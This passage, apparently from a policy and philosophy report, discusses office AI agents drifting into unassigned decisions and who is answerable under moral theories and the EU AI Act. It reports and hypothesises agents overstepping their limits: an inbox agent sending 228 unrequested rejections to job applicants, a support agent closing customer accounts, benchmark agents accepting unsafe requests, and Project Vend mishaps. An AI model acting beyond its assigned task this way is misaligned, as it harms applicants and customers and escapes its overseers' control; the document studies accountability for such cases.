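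A simulated user asks for every unsafe change in the benchmark, so the figures measure how often an agent goes along with a bad request and are not rates of drift. In a real office, an investigator could name the person who made the request. The results are more informative about the clinic, where staff widened the mail agent's job a little at a time, because the models were more likely to make the unsafe change when the request came after a few harmless ones than when it opened the conversation.

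In Anthropic's Project Vend experiments, Claude ran an office vending business with real customers and real money. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the business had lost money by the end of its first month in 2025. Claude had also proposed to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and tried to contact Anthropic's security team when someone pointed out that it was a computer program. Months later, Anthropic repeated the experiment with improved models, better oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO". Results in its own offices improved substantially, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

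Most of this was bad work within an assigned task, not drift, but the contrast between the two offices suggests that an agent that behaves sensibly among its developer's staff may behave quite differently among people who push it in other directions. This limits what a provider can learn about drift from trials on its own premises.

### How well an unvalidated system selects people

If an office agent starts selecting applicants, nobody will have checked whether it does this well. Even products sold for the purpose can be inconsistent. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, reports on tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The campaign group set up ten identical job listings and ten test candidates with the same CV, and sent one candidate to each listing. It then sent all ten to a single listing, and repeated both tests for a second occupation.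 Identical CVs received different scores on both platforms, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to mean an interview for one candidate and a rejection for another.

The group also submitted CVs that ChatGPT had written from the wording of the job description. These scored higher than the human-written ones, although they left out the names of employers and universities.

Employers designate both platforms for screening, so the test does not show drift. But an agent that makes up its criteria on a Friday afternoon seems unlikely to be more consistent. With 12 places for 240 people, a small change in score can move someone near the cut-off across it. The office agent also took its criteria from the job advertisement, so it might favour CVs that repeat the advertisement's phrases as much as the platforms did. A tired manager with 240 applications might also be inconsistent, but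 would at least know that a selection had taken place.

How an agent organises its work can also change the outcome. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compares two procedures on 600 constructed pairs of CVs and jobs, using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In the first, the model screens each CV in a single call. In the second, an agent for the candidate points out relevant evidence in the CV, and an agent for the employer weighs it against the job description. Each procedure selected some applicants whom the other rejected. On fresh runs, applicants selected only by the two-agent procedure were less likely to be selected again than those selected by both.

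An employer that buys a system to screen job applicants can pick one procedure and test it. If an office agent does the screening instead, it picks the procedure itself, and it might pass the applications to a subagent one week and read them itself the next. Applicants' chances could then depend on a choice of method that nobody at the firm knows about.

Bias can also develop while a system is in use. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a study in which researchers from Princeton and the University of Chicago had 15 language models play a hiring game. The models assigned candidates from four invented ethnic groups to jobs and learned after each choice whether the hire had succeeded. Every candidate was equally likely to succeed in every job, but the models still sorted the groups into different kinds of work, and did so more strongly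 than people who had played the game earlier. OpenAI's o3 showed the strongest bias. Within a family of models, the newer and larger ones with better reasoning were more biased.

The researchers attribute this to too little exploration. Suppose the first doctor hired from the Tufa, one of the invented groups, fails through bad luck. A player who wants the best result next time hires from another group and, if that doctor succeeds, has a reason to keep hiring from it. The player then never hires enough Tufa doctors to discover that the first result was chance. A stronger model draws firmer conclusions from the early results, which may be why it is more biased.

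The researchers told the models to assign people to jobs, so the game does not show that an agent would take on that work unasked. It also applies poorly to the jobs inbox, where the agent sends one batch of refusals and never learns how anyone would have performed. It fits the retailer's support agent better, if that agent runs every night and keeps a record of its results. Each time the agent closes the accounts of one type of customer, refund losses fall, which looks like success. But the agent cannot then find out whether those customers would have stopped asking for refunds anyway.

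## Whether anyone is morally responsible

Agents sometimes exceed their tasks, so an employer may one day have to account for rejections that nobody ordered. Suppose that the strongest of the 240 applicants was among the 228 rejected, and that the agent marked her down for the year she spent looking after a sick parent. She finds out and asks the firm who is responsible. Her question could mean four different things.

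She may want to know who or what caused the refusal. The agent did, but the manager's instruction and whoever let the agent send mail also contributed. Calling something a cause of harm is not a criticism of it, since storms cause harm too. She may be asking who is to blame, meaning who acted badly enough to deserve resentment or punishment. She may want someone to answer for the refusal. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener describes people as answerable when others can intelligibly ask them for the reasons behind their conduct. Giving those reasons takes more than describing what happened, which a bystander could do. Or she may be asking who owes her repair, such as an apology, money or a fresh look at her application. This is moral liability; courts decide legal liability using their own tests of fault and foreseeability.

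Causing harm, being to blame for it, and owing something afterwards do not always go together. A guest who faints and knocks over a vase has caused damage without being to blame for it, and might still owe the host an explanation and a new vase.

### The responsibility-gap argument

The best-known argument that nobody is responsible is in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator by supplying a manual that describes how the machine will behave. If the machine behaves as described and causes harm, the operator is responsible. If it has a flaw, the manufacturer is. Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that learn. In one example, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted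 this, because the system had changed its own settings since it went into service.

An office agent need not retrain itself to raise the same difficulty. Matthias also argues that designers of such machines hand part of their control to the environment, and the office agent started ranking people only when it found 240 applications for 12 slots. Adapted to the jobs inbox, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

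1. People are to blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over what produced it and could foresee it.
2. No human had enough control over the refusals or could foresee them.
3. Nobody can sensibly blame the agent.
4. So no one is to blame.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reaches a similar result by ruling out the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine in turn. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He argues that the programmers are not responsible if they warned buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and that in any case they control a truly autonomous system no more than parents control their adult children. The commanding officer took a risk, as officers do when they order long-range artillery fire, but Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame the officer for targets the machine itself chose. Punishing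 the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to bear the responsibility themselves. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because someone must be justly responsible for deaths in war.

Sparrow is writing about machines far more independent than an office agent, and he accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day were comparable to artillery. But the jobs case is harder than his in one respect. The officer ordered an attack and left only the choice of target to the machine, whereas the manager never ordered a selection. It is therefore less plausible that the manager accepted the risk of a bad selection.

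### How the premises fare in the office

Almost everyone accepts that blame requires some control and foresight, but the argument works only if it requires a great deal of both. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) cites psychological research suggesting that stereotypes, tiredness and surroundings influence people's decisions without their noticing, although the size of these effects is disputed. If blame required full knowledge and control, a human recruiter with an unconscious preference for people like themselves would escape it too. Matthias also demands too much foresight when he dismisses statistical knowledge. He says that knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help establish responsibility. But people are often to blame for running a known risk, even if they couldn't say when it would cause harm or to whom.

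The claim that no human had enough control or foresight looks weak in the jobs case. Matthias is thinking of machines that people cannot supervise, such as a cancer-screening system in a rural area with no pathologist. The jobs inbox had a manager, who could have added "don't reply to anyone yet", and the firm could have set the agent to hold outgoing mail for approval. They only needed to foresee that an agent with a mailbox full of applications, permission to send mail and an instruction to clear them all might send applicants something that mattered to them. They did not have to predict the criteria or the 228 names.

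Vallor and Vierkant attribute a general form of this reply to Himmelreich and Johnson, who hold that people who deploy a system they know to be unpredictable are responsible for deploying it. The usual objection is that not using such systems would mean giving up their benefits. This is somewhat persuasive for a self-driving car that is safer than a human driver, but much less so for the jobs inbox, where the firm could have kept the agent and switched off one permission.

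The premise that the agent itself is not morally responsible seems right. According to Vallor and Vierkant, a responsible agent needs at least moral awareness, reflection, understanding, motivation, deliberation and judgement, and existing autonomous systems fall short. The firm can restrict or delete the agent, but that is closer to maintenance than to punishment. Whether the law should treat an AI system as a person is a separate question. Even if an agent could bear some blame, the people involved would not bear less. Kiener, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, rejects the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount, so that each additional wrongdoer leaves less for the others.

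### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be too impaired to control the car when it crashes, but is to blame for having chosen to drink before driving. Philosophers call this tracing. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) extends it to cases that involve several people and a machine. Its example is a pilot whose collision-avoidance system takes over in an emergency. The pilot should have checked beforehand that the cockpit would allow them to do what they ought to do, or had someone check it for them. A pilot who skipped this check may be to blame for a collision they could no longer prevent. If the pilot did check, responsibility may lie with the engineers, inspectors or designers the pilot relied on.

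In the jobs case, blame could trace back to the manager who typed the instruction without checking the number of applications, the administrator who let the agent send mail from that address, or the provider that made sending without approval the default. But tracing works only if the earlier choice was careless, which depends on what the person could have known at the time. Far fewer people know that a scheduling instruction can turn into a selection procedure than know that alcohol impairs driving.

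Suppose a manager joined the firm on Thursday and was told at induction that the agent books interviews and writes to nobody without approval. An administrator had switched off the approval step a month earlier without telling anyone, and the inbox did not show how many messages it held. The manager is not to blame, because they could not have known that the agent would send 228 refusals. It would be unfair to search through what they did on Friday for some small lapse to blame for all of them. The administrator is probably at least partly to blame.

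But suppose the approval step was on and failed because of a fault that careful testing had missed. The firm had set sensible limits, the provider had been honest about the product, and everyone had acted reasonably. Then the conclusion of the gap argument is true and nobody is to blame, so tracing narrows the gap considerably but doesn't close it.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats took up the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give it two necessary conditions. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the situation and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, their version of tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand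 both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

The office agent fails the tracking condition. The paper describes an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of its wolf pictures had snow in the background. A gap in someone's work history may be a similarly misleading signal. It perhaps coincides with unsuitability often enough to look useful, but the agent can't learn from it why this applicant took a year off. An employer that cares about fair treatment would want that reason to count, and the agent had no way to take it into account.

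In discussing tracing, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Both philosophers accept that this leaves a responsibility gap, because no one both understands the weapon and takes responsibility for its use. A similar situation could easily arise in an office. The provider's engineers may know that their agent guesses when instructions are missing, but assume that customers will set limits. The manager knows that the mailbox is their job but thinks the agent only books appointments.

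The account is useful because it rules out superficial fixes, such as having a manager merely approve the agent's shortlist, which involves a person without giving them meaningful control. However, on this account a system may be outside human control if the people in charge don't perceive its actions as their own, which seems to reward firms for keeping their staff ignorant. The wording of the condition itself is better because it also covers anyone who was "in the position to understand". An employer that could have trained its managers but didn't should not benefit from their confusion.

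### Whether there is a gap to fill

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) rejects the debate's underlying assumption that machines' actions can leave a gap in responsibility. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises Tigard's reasoning as a dilemma. If responsibility traces to a human, there is no gap, because that person can answer for what the machine did. If it traces to nobody, and machines are not appropriate targets of blame, there is still no gap, because it was a mistake to demand that someone be blamed.

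This is a good reply to anyone who insists on blaming someone in the case where everyone took care. But the refused applicant can accept it and still have a complaint. Kiener points out that a responsibility gap involves both an absence of responsibility and a need for it, so there is no gap in the movements of the planets. The refusal, however, came in the firm's name, through a process in which applicants can expect someone to have had reasons. If nobody had any, she didn't get something she was entitled to expect, whether or not anyone deserves punishment.

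Tigard's wider view allows for this. Vallor and Vierkant report his observation that people already hold one another accountable for the unpredictable acts of creatures that aren't responsible themselves, such as dogs that bite. An owner who had no reason to expect the bite may not be a bad person, but they still have to respond to it.

### Answering and repairing without blame

Kiener gives the fullest defence of that intuition. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if he can say only that he took care and could not stop in time. In general, Kiener holds that people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.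 Showing that they took care can clear them of blame, but they must still answer for the harm. He names discrimination by hiring algorithms among the harms that developers and users must guard against.

By that standard, the employer is clearly answerable to the applicant. Even a manager who could not have known owes her an explanation, though "I was told it only booked interviews" might be enough. The firm has to explain more. It should tell her that software chose between the applicants, what seems to have counted against her, and why the firm let the software run.

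The argument also supports making amends. Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when someone fails to act on a reason, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who could not take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow. An employer that had reason to consider 240 applicants fairly, but did not, should reopen their files while the job is still vacant. If someone has already started the job, an apology and perhaps some money may be all the employer can offer.

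Matthias would object that when nobody is at fault, society usually shares the cost through insurance or taxes. That seems reasonable in his example of a space vehicle lost in a sandstorm on Mars. It's less attractive when one firm chose to use the agent and kept the savings, while the cost fell on strangers who never agreed to it.

Someone could also accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees to answer for whatever an autonomous machine does. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* argues that those who design or use medical AI can also take on responsibility for it. At the clinic, a senior doctor could agree to answer for every message that the mail agent moves to Monday. The promise could oblige the doctor to explain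 a delay and the clinic to put things right, but it could not make the doctor blameworthy for a delay that nobody could have prevented.

Vallor and Vierkant raise a more practical worry. Holding people responsible improves their conduct partly because they face the reactions of those they have harmed. A recruiter who has to tell a carer in person why her year at home counted against her will probably be more careful next time. The people behind an office agent may never hear from her. A standard letter from the legal department would give her a formal answer, but nobody would learn from it.

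### Many hands and the nearest human

Kiener acknowledges that if everyone who contributed to a harm is answerable for it, there may be too many people to hold to account, and picking out a few seems arbitrary. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty, which he called "the problem of many hands." So many public officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, where large teams write software in pieces and build on other firms' products.

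Small contributions that are harmless separately can cause harm together. In one of Kiener's examples, a self-driving car crashes because its software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and its owner has fitted tyres with less grip, though neither would have caused the crash alone. In the jobs case, the provider's agent might treat "clear the inbox" as an order to answer every message, and the employer might let it send mail. Without that permission, the agent would have left 228 unsent drafts, and the permission would have done no damage if the agent hadn't read the instruction that way.

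*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* distinguishes the difficulty of identifying who is to blame from misaligned control. Good records can help identify who is to blame by showing who changed the approval setting and when. They don't help with misaligned control, as when one person had the power to stop the agent but a different person understood it.

The number of people involved is less of an obstacle to answerability here than Kiener suggests. The applicant has reasons to begin with the employer in particular, since it invited her application, holds the records and gains from the agent's work. The employer can then take the matter up with the provider, and the provider with the model developer, so the applicant should not have to work out who trained the model.

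People tend to blame the person nearest the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a human who takes the blame for a system over which they had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver faced possible criminal charges.

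Elish's longer example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made matters worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters. News reports still focused on human error.

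The office manager also had misleading indicators, since the empty inbox and full calendar suggested success. If the story came out, the firm could easily discipline the manager for a careless instruction, while the provider went on advertising that customers can tell its agent what they want in a few words. One way to spot a crumple zone is to compare a person's share of the blame with what they could have seen and changed. The manager who joined on Thursday could have changed almost nothing. But a manager who knew about the 240 applications, and kept the instruction vague to avoid putting the criteria in writing, deserves most of the blame they get.

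### Whether failing to designate is a wrong

If the firm did wrong, it was by giving its office agent the power to make a decision about people without settling whether the agent may make it. It would be odd to blame the firm simply for not designating the agent as a recruiter, because it didn't want an automated recruiter, and nobody does wrong by failing to appoint someone to a job they don't want done. A firm can avoid the wrong by designating the agent and checking it properly, or by making sure that it cannot decide.

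In the jobs case this duty belongs mainly to the employer. A manager usually has no authority to adopt a selection system and can hardly be at fault for not adopting one, but should report any sign that the agent has started choosing. The provider has a supporting duty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers must not make it unreasonably hard for users to check what a system will do, and even Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a machine without properly warning of its dangers.

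The duty doesn't require an employer to list in advance every decision an agent could face, which nobody can do. Before connecting the jobs mailbox, someone could have asked, and answered within seconds, whether anything the agent did there might change an outsider's prospects. The retailer has even less excuse, because whoever gave its support agent both a target for refund losses and the power to close accounts had practically described the decision.

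How much foresight to expect also depends on the date. In 2023, a small firm could plausibly have said it had never heard of an agent making a decision unasked. By late 2026, agents in office simulations had made decisions that belonged to colleagues, so this excuse is becoming less plausible, at least for firms large enough to employ someone to follow such developments.

The clinic is the hardest of the three cases. Different people widened the mail agent's access, and each may have acted sensibly given what they knew. If so, none of them is much to blame. The clinic can still be at fault as an organisation, because it let the agent's access grow without assigning anyone to review all of it.

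## Intended purpose: who is answerable under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties before anything has gone wrong, whereas blaming the clinic means showing that it did something wrong. For the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, most of those duties depend on what the provider said the system was for. This works well for a product sold to screen CVs. If an office agent later starts screening CVs, who is answerable depends on what its provider had written about hiring. If the provider had ruled hiring out, it also depends on whether an employer can change an agent's purpose without meaning to.

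### How a use becomes high-risk

Article 3(12) of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, unless one of the exemptions for minor tasks applies. One listed use among several is enough, as the European Commission's draft guidelines say in discussing credit scoring. An agent sold for booking travel, filing expenses and shortlisting job applicants would therefore be high-risk even if a customer used it only to book trains.

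The provider has to classify the system before placing it on the EU market or putting it into service, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it for a listed purpose. The European Commission also states that a system whose intended purpose includes no listed use cannot be high-risk under Article 6(2). Read literally, this means that only a change of purpose could make the office agent high-risk, whatever it did on Friday.

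Article 3(13) of the Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Such misuse doesn't make a system high-risk, but the provider of a system that is already high-risk must allow for it when managing risks. Drift fits this definition awkwardly, because the manager did nothing unusual by asking an office agent to clear an inbox, and the surprising behaviour was the agent's. Connecting the agent to a jobs mailbox could count as the foreseeable human behaviour, but that would change little for an agent outside the high-risk category.

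The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and make the system accurate and robust. Before the system goes on sale, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against these requirements. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the logs. An employer would also have to tell its workers' representatives and the applicants that it was using the system. The carer whose application the agent refused could ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. The AI Act gives her none of these protections if the agent is not high-risk.

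### An agent sold for any office job

Suppose the provider claims on its website that the agent can take on any office job, but doesn't mention hiring there or in the contract. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently limit its use or exclude those uses. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

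Any limits on a system's use have to be clear, concrete and coherent across everything the provider publishes about it. A ban in the terms of service does not help if other material contradicts it. If a provider prohibits employment decisions in its terms but publishes a video in which the agent sorts job applications, the video would count against the provider under the draft.

On this reading the jobs case is fairly simple, because the agent was high-risk from the day it went on sale. It doesn't matter whether someone at the firm chose it for selecting staff or it drifted into that use. The original provider answers for the design and the missing conformity assessment, and the employer has a deployer's duties. In practice the employer would struggle to carry out those duties, because a provider that never thought of its product as a recruitment tool will not have explained how to oversee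 it as one. The provider makes the assessment itself, and national market surveillance authorities supervise it. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's briefing, warns that these authorities can impose penalties if the provider gets the assessment wrong.

The Act's wording counts against taking paragraph 12 at face value, which would make almost every general system high-risk. A capable model can rank CVs, mark exams and assess benefit claims, and any provider can foresee that customers will ask it to. But Article 25 refers to general-purpose AI systems that have not been classified as high-risk, so the legislators must have assumed that some exist. It is also a stretch to call an intention "specified" in a provider's materials when they don't mention it.

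The reply is that paragraph 12 applies only to providers that both advertise a system for everything and fail to exclude the high-risk uses consistently, so a provider that does not want the duties can rule those uses out. This seems a fair answer as far as the burden on providers goes. A firm that sells an agent for all office work earns money from customers who use it for hiring, so it is reasonable to make the firm either do the compliance work or prohibit that use.

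The reply helps applicants less. Paragraph 12 concerns how a provider describes its product and doesn't expressly require any technical barrier. A provider could exclude hiring in every document it publishes and still ship an agent that will rank 240 applicants if it finds their applications in an inbox. The manager thought the task was scheduling, so wouldn't have seen "not for employment decisions" as a warning. A more concrete exclusion would state that the agent may book interviews with people someone has already chosen, but must not choose whom to interview when there are more applicants than slots.

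### Whether the employer changed the purpose

If the provider clearly and consistently excluded hiring, the office agent was not high-risk when the employer bought it. Article 25(1)(c) covers anyone who modifies the intended purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the official online text with the 2026 amendments, a deployer that does this counts as the provider and takes on the provider's obligations. The original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system but remains the provider of its other customers' copies.

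The original provider must normally give its successor technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. But the European Commission's text removes this duty if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that accidentally became a provider would therefore have to document and test another firm's system, quite possibly without that firm's help.

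*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the most detailed discussion of how this applies to agents. It was written for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Its example of a clear case is a company that builds a recruitment tool on top of a general chat system. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's intended purpose, even though it hasn't altered the underlying software.

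Schnurr finds the next case harder. A company licenses the same system as an assistant for all its staff. HR staff still screen candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates systematically. It isn't clear whether this is close enough to selection to change the system's intended purpose. If it is, many employers are providers of high-risk systems without knowing it, which fits badly with the law's aim of reserving heavier duties for higher risks.

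When an agent takes up a listed use unprompted, the employer may not have made any choice that could be examined. Schnurr concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is "not well-suited" to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation it acts in.

One can reasonably argue that the employer did modify the purpose. It connected the agent to the jobs mailbox, let it send mail and told it to fill the interview slots. With 240 applications for 12 slots, filling them required choosing among applicants, so the employer had given the agent a selection task, whether or not the instruction mentioned selection.

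Footnote 44 of the European Commission's draft gives this argument some support. It concerns systems that evaluate tenders, where the bidder may be a self-employed person. Such a system is not high-risk merely because it could in theory be used to select people, but it stays outside the category only if its use does not result in a "de facto selection (or exclusion)" of the person instead of the proposal. This reasoning would protect the provider of an office agent that merely could rank applicants, but it also makes the outcome of actual use relevant, and the agent's use ended in the exclusion of 228 people. However, this is one footnote about tenders in a non-binding draft, and it is hard to reconcile with the draft's statement that the provider settles the classification before the system reaches the market.

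The argument that the employer did not modify the system's intended purpose starts with the wording of Article 25, under which a deployer becomes the provider if "they modify" that purpose. A purpose is something a person or firm has in mind. The employer's purpose was to get interviews booked, and the agent's unexpected behaviour did not change it. Treating the employer as a provider would also be impractical, because most of a provider's duties fall due before anyone uses the system for the high-risk purpose. An employer that became a provider at four o'clock on Friday would be in breach immediately, because it had not carried out a conformity assessment for a use it didn't know about. Nobody could comply with such a rule on the day, though it might make employers more careful about what they connect.

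The better reading is probably that a deployer modifies the intended purpose once it knows about the new use and keeps using the agent in the same way. If the manager notices the refusals in March and types the same instruction in April, the firm has accepted selection as one of the agent's uses, and Article 25(1)(c) can apply from then on. It is still unclear whose knowledge counts. The head of recruitment's is presumably enough, but that of a temp who saw one odd email may not be. A firm that never read its agent's outgoing mail should not be better off than one that checked, so the rule ought to cover firms that should have noticed the new use.

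The results for each version of the jobs case are then roughly as follows, assuming the high-risk duties already apply and the Commission keeps paragraph 12.

| How the agent was sold and used | Provider of a high-risk system | The employer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Sold for any office job, with hiring not excluded | The original provider | Has a deployer's duties, including telling applicants |
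| Terms exclude hiring, but the advertising shows it | The original provider | The same, though the employer may also have broken its contract |
| Hiring excluded throughout; the employer builds a shortlisting tool on it | The employer | Has both sets of duties, probably without the original provider's help |
| Hiring excluded throughout; the agent drifts once and nobody could have noticed | Probably nobody | Has no high-risk duties, but the GDPR still applies |
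| Hiring excluded throughout; the employer finds out and carries on | Probably the employer | Has both sets of duties from that point |

The fourth row is the gap in the Act. It is narrower than it first appears, because it exists only if the provider properly excluded hiring and the employer had no reason to notice. But both conditions are normal when a careful provider sells to an ordinary customer.

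Gradual change is harder to place in the table. At the clinic, staff widened the mail agent's job in steps, and no single step looked like a new purpose. Schnurr wants guidance on systems that come to serve high-risk purposes through the everyday actions of staff. For systems that are already high-risk, Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, while acknowledging that this would add paperwork. The same check would suit general agents, since it would give an organisation set dates for reviewing what its agent now does.

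### Several agents working together

Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft treats linked agents as one system, but only where their actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. A firm with such a purpose therefore can't avoid the high-risk category by dividing the work among several agents. The rule doesn't create a purpose where nobody had one, so if the office agent asks a subagent for 12 strong candidates, the classification still depends on whether anyone intended the two agents to select people.

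Responsibility can also be unclear when products from different firms are combined. Schnurr describes a hospital with four separately assessed systems. One estimates the risk of each operation, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. If the first provider recalibrates its system within its approved plan, the ward system may perform worse although nobody has changed it. No system has undergone a substantial modification, and it isn't obvious which provider should reassess what. An office that connects one firm's mail agent to another firm's scoring tool could face the same problem, but there the employer made the connection and is the natural party to ask about it.

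### The clinic and emergency triage

Annex III mostly lists systems "intended to be used" for a particular purpose. The European Commission describes point 5(d), on emergency services, as one of two exceptions to this wording. Point 5(d) covers systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, or "to be used to dispatch" emergency services or set priorities among them, and systems for emergency patient triage. A patient whose message the clinic's agent left until Monday might argue that "to be used" refers to what a system actually does, regardless of what its provider intended.

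The difference in wording probably doesn't support that reading. "Intended" most naturally applies to both halves of the sentence. The European Commission's draft also says that for all of Annex III, all that matters is whether the intended purpose includes a listed use, and its examples under point 5(d) still describe what systems are intended to do. So whether the entry covers a system depends on the provider's intended purpose.

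The clinic may also fall outside point 5(d) on its substance. The European Commission takes the meaning of an emergency call from EU telecoms law, which refers to contact with an officially recognised centre that receives requests for emergency help. Text messages count, but a clinic's ordinary mailbox is not such a centre. The clinic's case is closer to patient triage, for which the draft's examples include software that puts patients in order in an emergency department and a chatbot that judges how urgent messages to a mental health crisis service are. An agent that decides whether a message about chest pain can wait does much the same work, but the entry covers only emergency triage, and nobody set up the clinic's mailbox for emergencies.

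If so, even a clinic that deliberately told its agent to sort messages by urgency could be outside point 5(d). The agent might instead qualify as a medical device and be high-risk under the Act's separate rules for regulated products, but that also depends on what the provider intended it for. The retailer's use is even further from Annex III, which does not include ordinary customer accounts. Of the three cases, only the jobs inbox involves a use that Annex III plainly covers.

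### Provider or user

Commentators disagree about who should bear the burden. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt say that duties follow intended use, which is a fair description of the Act and leads to the gap in the fourth row of the table. Nannini and colleagues put more of the burden on the provider, which they expect to back any exclusion in its contracts with technical restrictions. This is more demanding than the wording of paragraph 12, but it deals better with drift, because a technical block on sending refusals works whatever the manager types.

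Law firms tend to warn the user. Barnes & Thornburg, for example, point out that deployers who modify or rebrand a high-risk system may take on a provider's obligations. This is correct, but it covers only the parts of Article 25 about systems already classified as high-risk. Article 25(1)(c) can apply without a technical change or a new label, so an employer that reads only this warning could wrongly conclude that it is safe as long as it leaves its office agent's software and branding alone.

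There is a good case for placing the duty on the provider first, because it can restrict the product once for all its customers, whereas each employer would have to discover the danger separately. But Schnurr notes that a firm selling access to a general system through an interface for other software may find it difficult or impossible to monitor all its customers' uses. The Act also doesn't appear to oblige a customer that changes the system's purpose to tell the original provider. A provider could therefore restrict selection in its standard product and never learn that an employer had connected a tool that restored it. Only the employer could have known in that case, so it makes sense for the duty to move to the employer.

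It is unsettled how far a provider must restrict its system by technical means. Schnurr asks what safeguards, if any, should back up a provider's statement that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr also points to a possible conflict within Article 25. A provider that has made such a statement need not help a customer that ignores it, but a separate paragraph, which has no matching exception, requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the help they will give.

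### What applies now

On any of these readings, no employer or provider owes high-risk duties for an office agent's refusals in December 2026, because the high-risk rules in Annex III will not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Artificial intelligence*, an update from the law firm Osborne Clarke, records that the European Parliament voted for the change on 16 June 2026.

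Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Providers that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as in development.

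Agents already on the market may be exempt for longer. According to the European Commission's draft, high-risk systems placed on the market before the rules apply need not comply until their design changes significantly. This exemption may not last long, because providers of office agents often replace the underlying model, but it is unclear whether a new model alone counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which could matter for a publicly run clinic.

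The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that agents count as AI systems, although the Act never mentions them. Since 2 August 2026, transparency duties have applied to agents intended to interact with people. A refused applicant may therefore be entitled to know that she was dealing with an AI system, if a one-way email counts as interaction. She would not learn from this who decided to refuse her.

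From December 2027, certain deployers will also have to assess how an Annex III system affects fundamental rights before they use it, and update the assessment if relevant elements change. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027. The duty falls mainly on public bodies and private firms that provide public services, so it will not apply to most employers. Like the other deployer duties, it presupposes that the organisation knows it is about to use a high-risk system.

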